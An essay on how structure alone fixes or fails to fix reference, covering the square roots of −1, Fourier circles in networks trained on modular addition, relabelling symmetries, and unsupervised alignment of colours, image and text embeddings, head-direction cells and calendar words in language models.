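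Breckenridge and Magidor treat "i" as an ordinary name. They argue that when someone says "let n be an arbitrary number", "n" refers to a particular number, perhaps 58, although nobody can know which. In the same way, they say, "i" refers to one of the two square roots of −1. Nothing about our behaviour, our brains or our surroundings determines which one, and nothing further explains why it is this root rather than the other. They compare our ignorance to not knowing how a coin will land when nothing in the present state of the world determines the result. An advantage of their view is that "i² = −1" is true in the same straightforward way as "2 + 2 = 4". The view also fits the fact that mathematicians seem to have succeeded in naming a number.

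The main objection is that what words mean should depend on how people use them. Breckenridge and Magidor accept that their view conflicts with this principle. They describe two possible worlds that differ only in facts about meaning. In both, Jill says "let Pierre be an arbitrary Frenchman", but "Pierre" refers to Jacques Chirac in one and Nicolas Sarkozy in the other. Similarly, on their view, two worlds could have the same mathematicians and the same textbooks while "i" refers to different square roots of −1. They reject the principle on grounds that they defend elsewhere, but the difference in reference does not seem to benefit anyone in either world.

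Their account of reasoning also has difficulty with numbers that nobody refers to. Suppose that there is such a number, and let n be one. If "n" now refers to it, somebody has referred to it, so the description used to introduce it is false. This doesn't directly threaten their treatment of i, since referring to a square root of −1 doesn't stop it from being one. But it does weaken their case, which rests largely on how well arbitrary reference explains this kind of reasoning. Breckenridge, in *Existential Instantiation, Arbitrary Reference and Supposition*, later gave up that explanation and proposed that we use such a symbol to refer to something that is only supposedly an instance. Boccuni and Woods, in *Structuralist Neologicism*, still use arbitrary reference to explain how number words refer.

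Mathematicians can leave the dispute open because no calculation depends on it. Leng imagines that God has labelled one root as the positive one and that our symbol happens to refer to the other. Our mathematics would be just as successful. So a practice can be exact even if nobody has answered "which one?", provided that everyone who shares a calculation makes the same choice throughout.

Physicists and electrical engineers have in effect made opposite choices. Physicists usually write the time dependence of a wave as e^(−iωt), while engineers write e^(jωt), with j as their symbol for a square root of −1. Replacing i with −j everywhere translates a physicist's formula into an engineer's, so a physicist writes the refractive index of an absorbing material as n + iκ and an engineer writes it as n − jκ. In both conventions, light fades as it passes through the material. Someone who combined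 the physicist's wave with the engineer's index, treating i and j as the same number, would wrongly predict that the light grows brighter.

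## Which number does a point on a neural network's circle stand for?

Changing the sign of every residue leaves every sum of residues true, just as swapping i with −i leaves every theorem about the complex numbers true. Small neural networks can learn to add residues, and researchers can read every weight in these networks. This lets them examine the vehicle itself in a way that nobody yet can with the brain of a rat or a mathematician.

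The residues modulo n are the whole numbers from 0 to n − 1, and modular addition wraps around at n. Modulo 7, 5 + 4 is 2, because 9 is 2 more than 7. A clock face works the same way modulo 12, so four hours after ten o'clock is two o'clock.

### Adding by turning

Suppose we place each residue a modulo n on a circle at the angle 2πfa/n, where f is a whole number called the frequency. Each step from a to a + 1 is then f/n of a full turn. Adding residues corresponds to adding angles, even when the sum wraps around past n, because n steps make exactly f full turns.

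Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found that small transformers (the type of network behind current language models) add in this way. Their account has four steps:

1. For a few frequencies f, the network turns each input a into cos(2πfa/n) and sin(2πfa/n), the coordinates of a point on a circle.
2. The middle layers combine the points for a and b into a point at the angle 2πf(a + b)/n, using identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.
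3. For each possible answer c, the output layer computes cos(2πf(a + b − c)/n). *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes this as undoing the rotation by c and checking how well the result matches.
4. The network adds up these cosines over its frequencies, and the answer with the highest total wins.

Every cosine equals 1 at the correct answer, but with a single frequency some wrong answers would score almost as high. In the main network that Nanda and colleagues studied, which adds modulo 113, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998 at frequency 14. The same answer scores −0.990 at frequency 35, so the two frequencies together rule it out.

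That network had one layer of attention (which moves information between positions in the input) and 512 hidden units. It trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon memorised them, but it began to answer the remaining pairs correctly only after about 10,000 passes through the training data, a delayed improvement known as grokking. It relied almost entirely on five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). When Nanda and colleagues removed every other frequency from the network's output scores, its error fell by 70 per cent. When they removed the directions in the hidden layer that carry these five, it did worse than guessing. Four more networks, which differed only in their random starting weights, used the same method with three or four frequencies each (one used 2, 9, 19 and 31).

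### What later experiments changed

Later researchers confirmed the circles but revised the second step. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, trained transformers and simpler networks without attention, each with one to four layers, on many different moduli. They found that a typical unit in the first layer adds two waves, one in a and one in b. Before the unit applies its threshold, its value is close to

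cos(2πf(a − s)/n) + cos(2πf(b − t)/n),

where s and t are shifts that vary from unit to unit. The unit then favours each answer c in proportion to cos(2πf(c − s − t)/n).

Their theory also explains why a handful of frequencies is enough. If a network picks m frequencies at random, the correct answer beats every wrong one by more than δm with probability at least ρ, provided that

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

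For n = 113, a margin of δ = 0.1 and a probability of ρ = 0.9, the right-hand side is about 5.2, so six frequencies suffice. The bound grows with the logarithm of n, and so did the number of frequencies in the trained networks. The exception was a network with a single hidden layer and no embedding matrix (the table of adjustable coordinates for the inputs), which used all of the roughly n/2 possible frequencies. McCracken and colleagues don't know why adding a layer or an embedding reduces the number so sharply.

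Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, studied the shape that all the units of one frequency form together. They trained four network designs to add modulo 59. Their appendix gives 703 networks of each design, while their main text gives 703 in all. Two of the designs were transformers, one with adjustable attention and one with fixed, uniform attention. Earlier work had concluded that the first adds angles, as in the second step above, and that the second averages the two points. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that both start by adding the two points as vectors and were almost indistinguishable by their measure.

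The vector sums fill a disc. Input pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the disc's centre, at half the angle of that sum. A pair lies closer to the centre when its two points are further apart on the circle. In these two designs, and in a third that adds the embeddings directly, two dimensions captured more than 99 per cent of the variation. The fourth design receives the two embeddings side by side and forms a torus (the surface of a ring doughnut), with one circle for each input. In all four designs, the output scores again lie close to a circle.

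The circles also appear outside these designs. Rangamani (2025), in *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks*, trained a recurrent network, which reads its inputs one after another, to add modulo 113, and found six frequencies: 6, 15, 20, 29, 47 and 54. Removing any one left accuracy above 99 per cent, while removing all six reduced it to 0.885 per cent, or one in 113. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, varied the training procedure for addition modulo 31. Every procedure that led to grokking produced the same method, although the effective number of units carrying it ranged from about 154 to 254 out of 256.

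The circles appear reliably, and the networks depend on them. These are good reasons to call the circles structural representations, but they aren't enough to determine which residue each point represents.

### Renaming the residues

Let n be a prime number and u any residue except 0. Multiplying every residue by u is an automorphism of modular addition:

- It is one-to-one. If ua and ub are the same residue, then n divides u(a − b). Since n is prime and doesn't divide u, it divides a − b, so a and b are the same residue.
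- It preserves sums, because ua + ub = u(a + b).

Modulo 7, for instance, tripling turns the true sum 2 + 4 = 6 into 6 + 5 = 4, which is also true.

There are no other automorphisms. If g preserves sums, then g(2) = g(1) + g(1), g(3) = g(2) + g(1), and so on, so g(a) is a times g(1). The value of g(1) can't be 0, because g would then send every residue to 0. Addition modulo a prime n therefore has n − 1 automorphisms, one for each nonzero value of g(1).

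The circle with n = 7 and f = 3 shows what such a renaming does. Each residue a sits 3a/7 of a turn from the start, ignoring whole turns.

| Sevenths of a turn | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residue at that point | 0 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| New name (three times the residue) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

The order around the circle is 0, 5, 3, 1, 6, 4, 2. To add 5 and 4, we add one seventh of a turn to five sevenths, which takes us to the point for 2, the correct answer. Under the new names, the same movement represents 1 + 5 = 6, which is also correct. Renaming the points turns the frequency-3 circle into the frequency-1 circle without moving any of them.

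McCracken and colleagues use this renaming as a tool and call it remapping. They look for the step d that satisfies df = 1 modulo n. In the example d is 5, which is also the difference between each residue and the next one around the circle. After remapping, units with different frequencies become comparable, and one unit from each of three designs of network turned out to trace the same kind of wave, with frequency 1. (The formula in their definition runs the renaming backwards. Taken literally, it turns frequency f into f², which here is 2. Multiplying each residue by f gives the frequency of 1 that their plots show.)

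If n isn't prime, only multipliers that share no factor with n are one-to-one. Modulo 66 there are 20 of them, and none can turn a frequency-11 circle into a frequency-1 circle. The frequency-11 circle has only six points, each shared by 11 residues that leave the same remainder when divided by 6. So each point stands for a remainder rather than a single residue, however we rename the residues.

### How many relabellings keep the task true?

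So far the two inputs and the answer have all used the same names, but a network may not require that. The networks of Nanda and colleagues use one embedding matrix for both inputs and a separate matrix for the answers, and nothing ties the input for 5 to the answer 5. Sager and colleagues also gave each input its own set of connections.

To count the possibilities, let α rename the first input, β the second and γ the answer. The task stays true if

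α(a) + β(b) = γ(a + b) for all residues a and b.

Write s for α(0) and t for β(0).

1. Setting b = 0 gives γ(a) = α(a) + t, so α(a) = γ(a) − t.
2. Setting a = 0 gives γ(b) = s + β(b), so β(b) = γ(b) − s.
3. Let g(a) = γ(a) − s − t. Then α(a) = g(a) + s, β(b) = g(b) + t and γ(c) = g(c) + s + t.
4. Substituting these into the condition leaves g(a) + g(b) = g(a + b). So g is an automorphism, which means that it multiplies by some nonzero u.

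Every permitted relabelling therefore takes a to ua + s, b to ub + t and c to uc + s + t. Conversely, every choice of u, s and t works, since (ua + s) + (ub + t) = u(a + b) + s + t. With n = 113 there are 112 choices for u and 113 each for s and t, which makes 112 × 113 × 113 = 1,430,128 relabellings.

If the two inputs use the same names, α and β are the same, so s = t, which leaves 112 × 113 = 12,656 possibilities. If the answer also uses those names, s must equal s + s, so s = 0 and only the 112 multipliers remain.

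| Which names are shared | Permitted relabellings | n = 7 | n = 113 | Is 0 singled out? | Anchors needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both inputs and the answer | a to ua, c to uc | 6 | 112 | yes | 1 |
| The two inputs only | a to ua + s, c to uc + 2s | 42 | 12,656 | no | 2 |
| None | a to ua + s, b to ub + t, c to uc + s + t | 294 | 1,430,128 | no | 3 |

The residue 0 keeps its name under every relabelling only in the first case. There, it is the one residue that gives itself when added to itself, a description that requires inputs and answers to share names. In the other two cases, a shift can move the input 0 to any residue. For example, raising every input by 1 and every answer by 2 turns 3 + 4 = 7 into 4 + 5 = 9.

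The last column gives the base size. With shared names, anchoring any nonzero residue forces u to be 1, while anchoring 0 rules out no relabellings. With separate names for all three lists, one anchor on each list is enough, unless the anchored answer is the sum of the two anchored inputs, in which case it follows from the other two anchors and rules out nothing further. Two anchors can't be enough, because they have only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of destinations, too few to distinguish 1,430,128 relabellings.

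The derivation also explains why Rangamani's recurrent network used the same six frequencies in its input and output matrices, although nothing in the design tied the two matrices together. Shifts can differ between inputs and answers, but the multiplier u must be the same for both inputs and the answer, and only u changes a frequency.

### The symmetries of one trained network

These relabellings preserve the task, but most of them change the structure of any particular network that has learned it. If we rename each residue a as ua, a circle of frequency f becomes one of frequency f/u modulo n. In the main network of Nanda and colleagues, multiplying every name by 14 turns the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 into 1, 54, 11, 3 and 36. (Frequencies f and n − f count as the same here because they place the residues on the same circle in opposite directions.) The renamed network still adds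 correctly, but anyone who listed its frequencies would notice the difference.

Negation, the multiplier u = −1, is an exception. It moves the residue at each angle to the negative of that angle, so it reflects every circle, as conjugation reflects the complex plane. It leaves the list of frequencies unchanged, and it leaves every score in the idealised method unchanged because cos(−x) = cos x. For the five frequencies above, 1 and −1 are the only multipliers that preserve the list. We can check this by testing each candidate on the other four frequencies, since any multiplier that preserves the list must take 14 to one of the five, up to sign.

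Shifts also preserve the list, because they only rotate the circles. Renaming each input x as x + s and the answer c as c + 2s leaves a + b − c, and so the idealised scores, unchanged. If only the two inputs must share names, an idealised network therefore has 2 × 113 = 226 of the task's 12,656 symmetries. If the answer must use the same names too, it has two of 112. A real network only approximates its cosines, so these symmetries are only approximate for its weights.

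When n is prime, the frequencies cannot help us choose among the multipliers, because training does not favor any frequency over another. If it favored low frequencies, for example, we could reject a naming that made them high. Suppose that the starting weights are random and drawn in the same way for every token (each symbol that the network can receive or produce), and that we rename the tokens using a multiplier u before training. Each run then ends with the same weights as before under the new names, so training is equivariant. A run that would have produced frequency f now produces f divided by u, and the renamed starting weights were just as likely as the original ones. Since some multiplier carries any frequency to any other, all frequencies must be equally likely.

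A network's frequencies depend on the chance conditions in which its training began, and carry no information about which token is the number 1. In experiments reported in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026), the units of a network trained on every input pair spread almost evenly over all the nonzero frequencies, and their shifts were also uniform. In the analysis of *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), each unit begins with a random mixture of frequencies that grow independently, and the one with the best start stays ahead. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, also attribute the outcome to random differences in the starting weights, and add that weight decay, which steadily shrinks all the weights, sets a threshold that a frequency has to pass.

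### Tokens and numbers

We can answer part of this question by tracing the network's weights, which establish which input token each point stands for. A network that adds modulo 113 has 113 input slots, and the researcher enters a residue by setting one slot to 1 and the rest to 0. Each slot connects to its own column of the embedding matrix, and that column contains the slot's point on every circle.

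It is less clear which number the token stands for. Researchers generate the training data by treating slot 5 as the number 5. Suppose a colleague instead treats each slot i as 3i modulo 113, for both inputs and answers, so that slot 5 stands for 15. The colleague computes every sum correctly and records the input and answer slots. The resulting table is identical to the original because 3i + 3j = 3(i + j). A network trained on it with the same starting weights would end up the same, and its point for slot 5 could equally well stand for 15.

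*Grokking* (2022), the paper that first reported the delayed improvement, describes the entries of such tables as "discrete symbols with no internal structure". The network can learn about them only from how they combine. The inputs have no numerical meaning, since the vector for slot 5 is exactly as far from the vector for slot 6 as from the vector for slot 90. *Mechanistic Insights into Grokking from the Embedding Layer* (2025) is therefore wrong to say that the embedding layer strips them "of their numerical meanings". Language models also arrange words for days or months in circles, but they can learn about those words from the many other sentences in which they occur.

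The network is trained on a random 30 per cent of the table, but this sample doesn't settle which number each slot stands for. Tripling carries the sampled pairs to different pairs, so the sample is a fact about the tokens that tripling doesn't preserve. However, no relation among the numbers corresponds to it, since nothing in arithmetic distinguishes the sums that a researcher happened to draw. The colleague who reads slot i as 3i will describe the same sample as a different set of sums, and a random draw could equally well have produced either set.

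Many relations between tokens are fixed even without names. Under every relabelling, the network represents the same answer token as the sum of any two given input tokens. If inputs and answers share names, ratios are also fixed. When one nonzero token stands for three times what another stands for, it does so under every relabelling, because multiplying by u turns a into ua and 3a into 3ua. If only the inputs share names, relabellings can also shift the numbers, which changes their ratios. Shifts don't change whether one input is midway between two others, meaning that twice the first equals the sum of the other two.

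Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, say a model has principled understanding when it replaces memorised facts with a compact circuit that connects them. By that standard, the addition networks plausibly understand a principle, namely how 113 things combine. This principle is the same under all the namings.

### Would multiplication help?

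With multiplication modulo a prime, even the operation is ambiguous. Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, trained a transformer to multiply the residues 1 to 112 modulo 113. Each of these residues is a power of 3 modulo 113. If we rename each residue by its exponent, called its discrete logarithm, multiplying residues becomes adding exponents modulo 112, since 3^x × 3^y = 3^(x+y). The multiplication table modulo 113, without 0, is therefore the addition table modulo 112 with the numbers relabeled.

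Nguyen found that none of the trained network's 512 units had a single dominant frequency when the residues were labeled by their ordinary values. When each residue was labeled by its exponent as a power of 3, 496 of the units had one, and the embedding concentrated on four frequencies: 2, 8, 47 and 56. The circle for frequency 56 has only two points, one for the even powers of 3 and one for the odd powers. Each point stands for 56 residues, and the even powers are exactly the residues that are squares.

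This network's structure fits both multiplication modulo 113 and addition modulo 112. The base for the exponents doesn't have to be 3. Any of 48 residues would work, so the multiplication table has 48 automorphisms. All of them leave 1 in place, because it is the only nonzero residue that equals its own square.

Addition with shared names singles out 0, and multiplication singles out 1. A task that includes both, using the same names throughout, singles out every residue. An automorphism of such a task has to preserve sums, so it multiplies every residue by some fixed u. It also has to preserve 1 × 1 = 1, which becomes u × u = u. Since u isn't 0, we can divide by it to get u = 1, so the structure is rigid and needs no anchor. For example, tripling modulo 7 preserves sums, but it turns 2 × 2 = 4 into 6 × 6 = 5, which is false because 6 × 6 = 1.

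The result still holds when inputs and answers have separate names, as in the design of Nanda and colleagues, provided that both operations use the same input names and the same answer names. In a multiplication table, the row for 0 repeats a single answer, while every other row contains each answer once. The input 0 must therefore keep its name, which rules out all the shifts. The argument from 1 × 1 = 1 then rules out every multiplier except 1.

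Training one network on both tables, with the same tokens and an extra symbol for the operation, would thus give a target with no rival assignments. To rule out the rivals, the network would also have to represent both operations with the same vehicles. If it used one set of circles for sums and an unconnected set for products, each set on its own would still allow the rivals that its table allows.

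## Can labels be recovered from structure alone in real domains?

In principle, someone who knew only the structure of a network trained on both addition and multiplication could work out every token's label. Researchers now attempt the same with colours, photographs and brain cells. They call the task unsupervised alignment. They start with two unlabelled sets of items and the distances within each set, then look for the pairing that makes the distances agree best.

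### Pairing items by their distances

A widely used method is Gromov–Wasserstein optimal transport. Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2024), in *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*, used it to compare people's colour judgements with those of language models. It works as follows:

1. Record how different every two items in a set seem, and scale the results to run from 0 to 1. Write D_ij for items i and j of the first set, and D′_kl for items k and l of the second.
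2. Start with a random plan Γ, in which Γ_ik is the share of item i that goes to item k.
3. Work out the cost of the plan by adding up (D_ij − D′_kl)² Γ_ik Γ_jl over all i, j, k and l. The cost is low if any two items are about as far apart as the two items they go to.
4. Adjust the plan until no small change lowers the cost. The search can get stuck on a poor plan, so repeat it from many random starts (500 in this study) and keep the cheapest result.
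5. Only now look at the labels, and count how many items the plan pairs with their namesakes.

Suppose two people each judge three shades, and both put the unscaled distances at 0.9 between black and grey, 1.1 between grey and white, and 2 between black and white. Under the true pairing, the total squared difference between their distances is 0. The reversed pairing, which matches one person's black with the other's white, compares 0.9 with 1.1 and 1.1 with 0.9, so the total is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08, counting each pair of shades once. If grey lay exactly midway, the total for the reversed pairing would also be 0, and the method could not distinguish it from the true one.

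Xu and Kanan (2026) prove the general result in *More Data Cannot Break a Symmetry*. If σ is an automorphism of the first set of distances, then applying σ before any pairing π leaves the cost of π unchanged. Unlike the proof about rival assignments, this result does not require a perfect fit. Real data never fit perfectly, but each pairing still ties with all its rivals as long as one of the two sets is exactly symmetric.

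*Revisiting invariances and introducing priors in Gromov-Wasserstein distances* (2023) offers a remedy for such ties. It modifies the method to use prior knowledge about which items belong together, which amounts to adding anchors. Xu and Kanan point out that this knowledge must not have the same symmetry as the structure. If the stimuli are evenly spaced around a circle and the added features rotate along with them, the tie remains.

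### How far is a set from symmetric?

Xu and Kanan show that, for larger sets, the gap in mismatch between the best pairing and the next best is a misleading measure of how far a set is from symmetric. The gap was 0.08 for the three shades and would be zero if grey lay midway. Xu and Kanan compared two published sets of colours, using distances from a standard colour space. For nine evenly spaced, fully saturated hues, the lowest mismatch of any wrong relabelling is 0.0794. For 93 colours that vary in every respect, it is only 0.0025. The larger set seems closer to symmetric, yet it is the one that supports a published alignment of people's judgements.

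This is because a large set contains near-duplicates. Swapping two almost identical shades of orange barely changes the structure, and it also does little harm. Xu and Kanan therefore measure the smallest structural change caused by any relabelling that moves at least half the items by more than a quarter of the set's diameter. They call this the catastrophic cost and take the lowest value over several candidate colour spaces. It is 0.33 for the 93 colours. For the nine hues it is exactly zero, because one of the candidate spaces places hues evenly on a circle. It is also zero for twelve evenly spaced tones in an octave, twelve directions of motion, and a five-by-five grid.

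More computation doesn't help when the target is exactly symmetric. Xu and Kanan simulated a symmetric ring of nine colours and increased the number of restarts from 5 to 320, but the average error barely changed, from 0.638 to 0.623. Every solution was a rotation or reflection of the true pairing and fit the structure equally well. With the same noise, nine irregularly placed colours were matched correctly at every setting.

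With people's actual judgements of the nine hues, however, the method recovered every label when given enough restarts. In those judgements, even rotating the hues produces a mismatch of 0.26. The experimenters had chosen a set that could have been symmetric, but human colour vision is uneven enough to break the symmetry.

### Colours in people and language models

In *Is my "red" your "red"?*, Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025) asked 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 colour-blind people, most of whom probably had the red–green kind, to rate how different the 93 colours looked from one another, two at a time. There are 4,371 pairs, counting each colour with itself, and nobody rated more than 162, so the team combined the ratings of 128 people at a time. For each comparison, they aligned 20 random pairs of these groups.

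The 2024 study compared all participants with typical vision to GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, two OpenAI language models that received each colour as a short code. It used two standard colour spaces, RGB and LAB, as controls. Random pairing would match 1.1 per cent of the colours correctly.

| Comparison with people of typical vision, unless stated | Correlation of the distances | Colours matched correctly |
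|---|---|---|
| Another group with typical vision | 0.88 | 51% |
| Colour-blind group with colour-blind group | 0.91 | 57% |
| Colour-blind group | 0.66 | 3.8% |
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| LAB | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| RGB | 0.60 | 5.4% |

(The first three correlations come from single examples, and the other four compare ranks, so the two kinds are not strictly comparable. The first three percentages are averages over 20 pairs of groups.)

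A high correlation evidently doesn't guarantee a match. LAB correlates better with people than GPT-3.5 does, but fewer of its colours are matched to their namesakes. We compute the correlation with red already paired with red, so it doesn't measure how well some other pairing would have done.

Most errors in matching groups with typical vision were small, and the true colour was among the plan's five most likely candidates 94 per cent of the time. This is a new kind of evidence about Palmer's three exchanges. If swapping red with green preserved all the judged similarities, the search should have settled on the swapped pairing about as often as on the true one. It didn't, so the ratings of 128 people are enough to show that the swap changes some of those similarities.

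Alignment between typical and colour-blind groups fails for a different reason than alignment on a symmetric ring. Colour-blind groups align well with each other, so their colours have no large symmetry either. But their reds and greens lie close together, so their structure differs from that of typical groups. The costs confirm this, since the best plan across the two kinds of group consistently had a higher cost than the best plan within either kind, whereas a wrong plan on a symmetric ring can have zero cost.

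GPT-4's 91 per cent came from a comparison with the average ratings of all 426 people, which are less noisy than those of a group of 128, so it doesn't mean that GPT-4 judges colours more like people than other people do. GPT-4 may also have learned from text how people describe similar colours. In *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken*, the philosopher Allen objects that language models' similarity judgements can match ours, but it doesn't follow that the models have colour experiences. Kawakita and colleagues agree that a match is only a necessary condition for two people to have the same experiences. They also compared groups, and estimate that aligning individuals reliably would take more than 4,000 judgements from each person.

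### Pictures and words

Colours are a small domain, and the experimenters chose every item. A harder test is matching a vision model trained only on images with a language model trained only on text. Each model turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the distances between embeddings form a structure we can compare across models.

In *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025) began with ten kinds of object, such as cats, dogs and aeroplanes. They averaged the embeddings of many pictures of each kind, did the same for descriptions, and checked all 3,628,800 ways of matching the ten picture averages to the ten description averages. The best vision model matched 80 per cent of the kinds correctly on one image collection and 100 per cent on another. Accuracy fell as the number of kinds grew,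 even though the team chose the kinds that the two models represented most similarly. Schnaus and colleagues mention symmetry as one possible source of ambiguity, along with concepts like freedom of speech that have no typical picture.

A poor search can be mistaken for a lack of structure. In one test where the optimal pairing was entirely correct, a standard optimal-transport solver never found it and got only a third of the matches right.

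A year later, *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues, 2026) aligned tens of thousands of individual photographs and captions, using data that did not include any photograph's own caption. The method sorts each collection into 30 clusters and matches the clusters by the similarities among them. It then alternates between pairing photographs with captions and rotating or reflecting one space to fit the pairs, until the result stops changing.

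The alignment score is the share of captions ranked above the true one for new photographs. A perfect method scores 0 and guessing scores 0.5. The average was 0.154 over 21 pairs of models, and 0.236 when the captions came from a different collection. CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned images, scores 0.0006. The unpaired method usually found the right sort of scene but often missed the exact caption. These are the harmless errors that Xu and Kanan distinguish from catastrophic ones.

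The method still fails for many pairs of models. Yin, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *From Pairwise to Collective*, ran it on 21 pairs with five random seeds each, and 68 of the 105 runs failed, meaning they scored above 0.05. They then combined seven vision models into one space and three language models into another. This requires no captions, because all the vision models processed the same images and all the language models processed the same texts. After they aligned the two combined spaces once, none of the 105 cases failed, and the average score improved from 0.146 to 0.010.

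The improvement suggests that the failures came from distortions particular to each model, which partly cancel when the models are combined. The two combined spaces were more alike than the spaces of any single vision model and language model. A large symmetry in the photographs that every vision model preserved would not explain the improvement, because the combined space would have preserved it too, and the alignment would still have had several equally good solutions.

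Matching text with text is easier still. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, were the first to translate embeddings between language models without any paired texts. They warn that someone who stole a database of embeddings could use this to learn about the documents behind it. In tests by Schnaus and colleagues, where lower scores are better, the original method averaged 0.41 over ten pairs of models, not far from guessing, while the newer one scored 0.0000. The structure was therefore enough to determine the labels, but the original method's search wasn't good enough to find them.

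Someone without labels may not know whether an alignment has worked. Schnaus and colleagues found that alignment succeeds when the two spaces have similar geometry, but the usual measures of similarity require matched examples. Yin and colleagues add that wrong pairings can score well. They partly address this by checking whether other pairs of models, aligned separately, support the same matches.

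### The ring in the brain

Head-direction cells are a more symmetric case. Each cell fires most when an animal's head points in a particular direction. In *Revealing neural correlates of behavior without behavioral measurements*, researchers analyzed recordings from mice as they foraged and slept. They treated the activity of all the cells at one moment as a point, and plotted the points without using any record of where the mice were facing. The points formed a ring both when the mice were awake and during REM sleep.

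The position of the activity on this ring can stand in for the direction of the head. *Local origin of excitatory–inhibitory tuning equivalence in a cortical network* calls the angle on the ring the virtual head direction. Plotting each cell's firing against the virtual direction gave the same curves as plotting it against the real one.

Every rotation and reflection of a uniform ring preserves the distances between its points, so those distances can't show which point is north or which way round the ring corresponds to turning left. To compare the virtual angle with the real one, researchers have to choose a zero point and a direction of rotation, and only a record of the animal's behaviour can show which choice is correct. Watching the activity move doesn't settle the direction of rotation either, if the animal turns left and right equally often and in the same way. The ring does show the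 size of a turn, such as 90 degrees, but not where the head started or which way it turned.

The animal's senses normally keep the position on the ring aligned with the direction of its head. *Flexible cue anchoring strategies enable stable head direction coding* reports that when animals could neither see nor smell, individual cells no longer had stable preferred directions. The cells' joint activity still formed a ring, but the position on it drifted away from the true direction of the head.

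Real rings of cells aren't perfectly uniform, but *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) gives a reason for caution about using their irregularities as landmarks. In the paper's simplest model, four neurons have preferred directions a quarter turn apart, and an angle φ sets where the first one points. We can recover the encoded direction perfectly from the neurons' responses at any φ, but the similarity between the responses to two directions a quarter turn apart is sin φ cos φ, which is 0 when φ is 0 and one half when φ is 45 degrees.

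Suppose two animals have this code, one with φ at 0 and the other with φ at 45 degrees. Rotating the first animal's directions by 45 degrees makes all the similarities agree exactly, whereas the true pairing leaves a mismatch. Unsupervised alignment would therefore produce a wrong pairing, because it would match irregularities that belong to the neurons, not to the directions. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth note that the value of φ matters if some directions have a special role in the animal's task.

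### A compass in a prompt

In *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, Patel and Pavlick (2022) tested whether a language model trained only on text could connect its direction words to a simple world. They drew each world as a grid of zeros with a single 1, whose position stood for a direction. They supplied the missing anchors in the prompt by giving examples of some directions, such as north, east and northeast, and then asked the model to name another, such as south or west.

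Because a model might have memorised grids like these from the web, Patel and Pavlick repeated the test in worlds rotated by 90, 180 and 270 degrees, where "north" might label a 1 on the right-hand side. In a third version, they assigned the words to positions at random. GPT-3, the largest model they tried, gave the right word 30 per cent of the time in the original world, 29 per cent in the rotated worlds and 8 per cent in the random one. Picking one of the eight direction words at random would be right 13 per cent of the time. The smaller models scored close to that level in both the original and rotated worlds.

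GPT-3 dates from 2020, so its scores are no guide to current models, but the design of the test is still instructive. The relations among the direction words are the same in the true world and the rotated ones, so the model can't use them to work out which world it is in. It can use the examples in the prompt, because north and east are adjacent, and two adjacent directions are exactly enough to fix the rest of the compass. The model then had to work out the other directions from what it had learned about how the words are related. The equal scores are evidence that it used those relations, but they don't show that it had connected "north" to any direction before the prompt.

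Patel and Pavlick ran a similar test with 367 named colours. The colours came from a 2021 study by Mostafa Abdou and colleagues of whether language models capture the structure of perceived colour without seeing any. Each colour is a point with red, green and blue values, and Patel and Pavlick rotated all the points together around a fixed axis. GPT-3 scored 23 per cent with the true colours, 21 per cent with the rotated ones and 11 per cent with scrambled ones.

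A quarter turn of the compass carries the eight directions onto one another, so it is a symmetry of the set. But rotating the 367 colours carries them to new points, most of which needn't be where any named colour was before. The result is an isomorphic copy of the colours, with the same relations between its points. The test shows that GPT-3 could use this copy about as well as the original, but it doesn't show that the colours themselves are symmetric.

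### Weekdays and months

Language models place the months and the weekdays on circles that look symmetric. If being neighbours were the only relation, the months would have 24 automorphisms and the weekdays 14. But months also differ in length, and an automorphism that preserves length must fix February, the only month with fewer than 30 days. Apart from the identity, only one reflection fixes February, and it swaps December, which has 31 days, with April, which has 30. Month lengths therefore rule out every automorphism of the months except the identity.

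The days of the week all have the same length, but in much of the world Saturday and Sunday are days off. The only nontrivial automorphism that preserves both the weekend and which days are adjacent swaps Saturday with Sunday, Friday with Monday, and Thursday with Tuesday. Adding the relation "the next day" excludes this automorphism too, provided we know which relation in the model corresponds to "next" rather than "previous".

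These facts help only if the model's circle reflects them, and twelve evenly spaced points don't reflect the lengths of the months. What a language model learns about the words from other sentences can make up for this. For example, December often occurs with "Christmas", and rotating the months would break that link unless the date of Christmas moved too. Counts of how often two months occur together in text would be as symmetric as the circle if they depended only on how far apart the months are.

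Only some of the irregularities in text reflect the calendar. "May" and "march" are also verbs, which makes the two words unusual but has nothing to do with the months they name. Similarly, the random sample of sums used to train an addition network distinguishes the tokens, but not by any property of the numbers they represent. Seasonal associations depend on both the calendar and the place. Snow is associated with January in Canada but with July in southern Australia, so it identifies a month only if we also know where the text was written.

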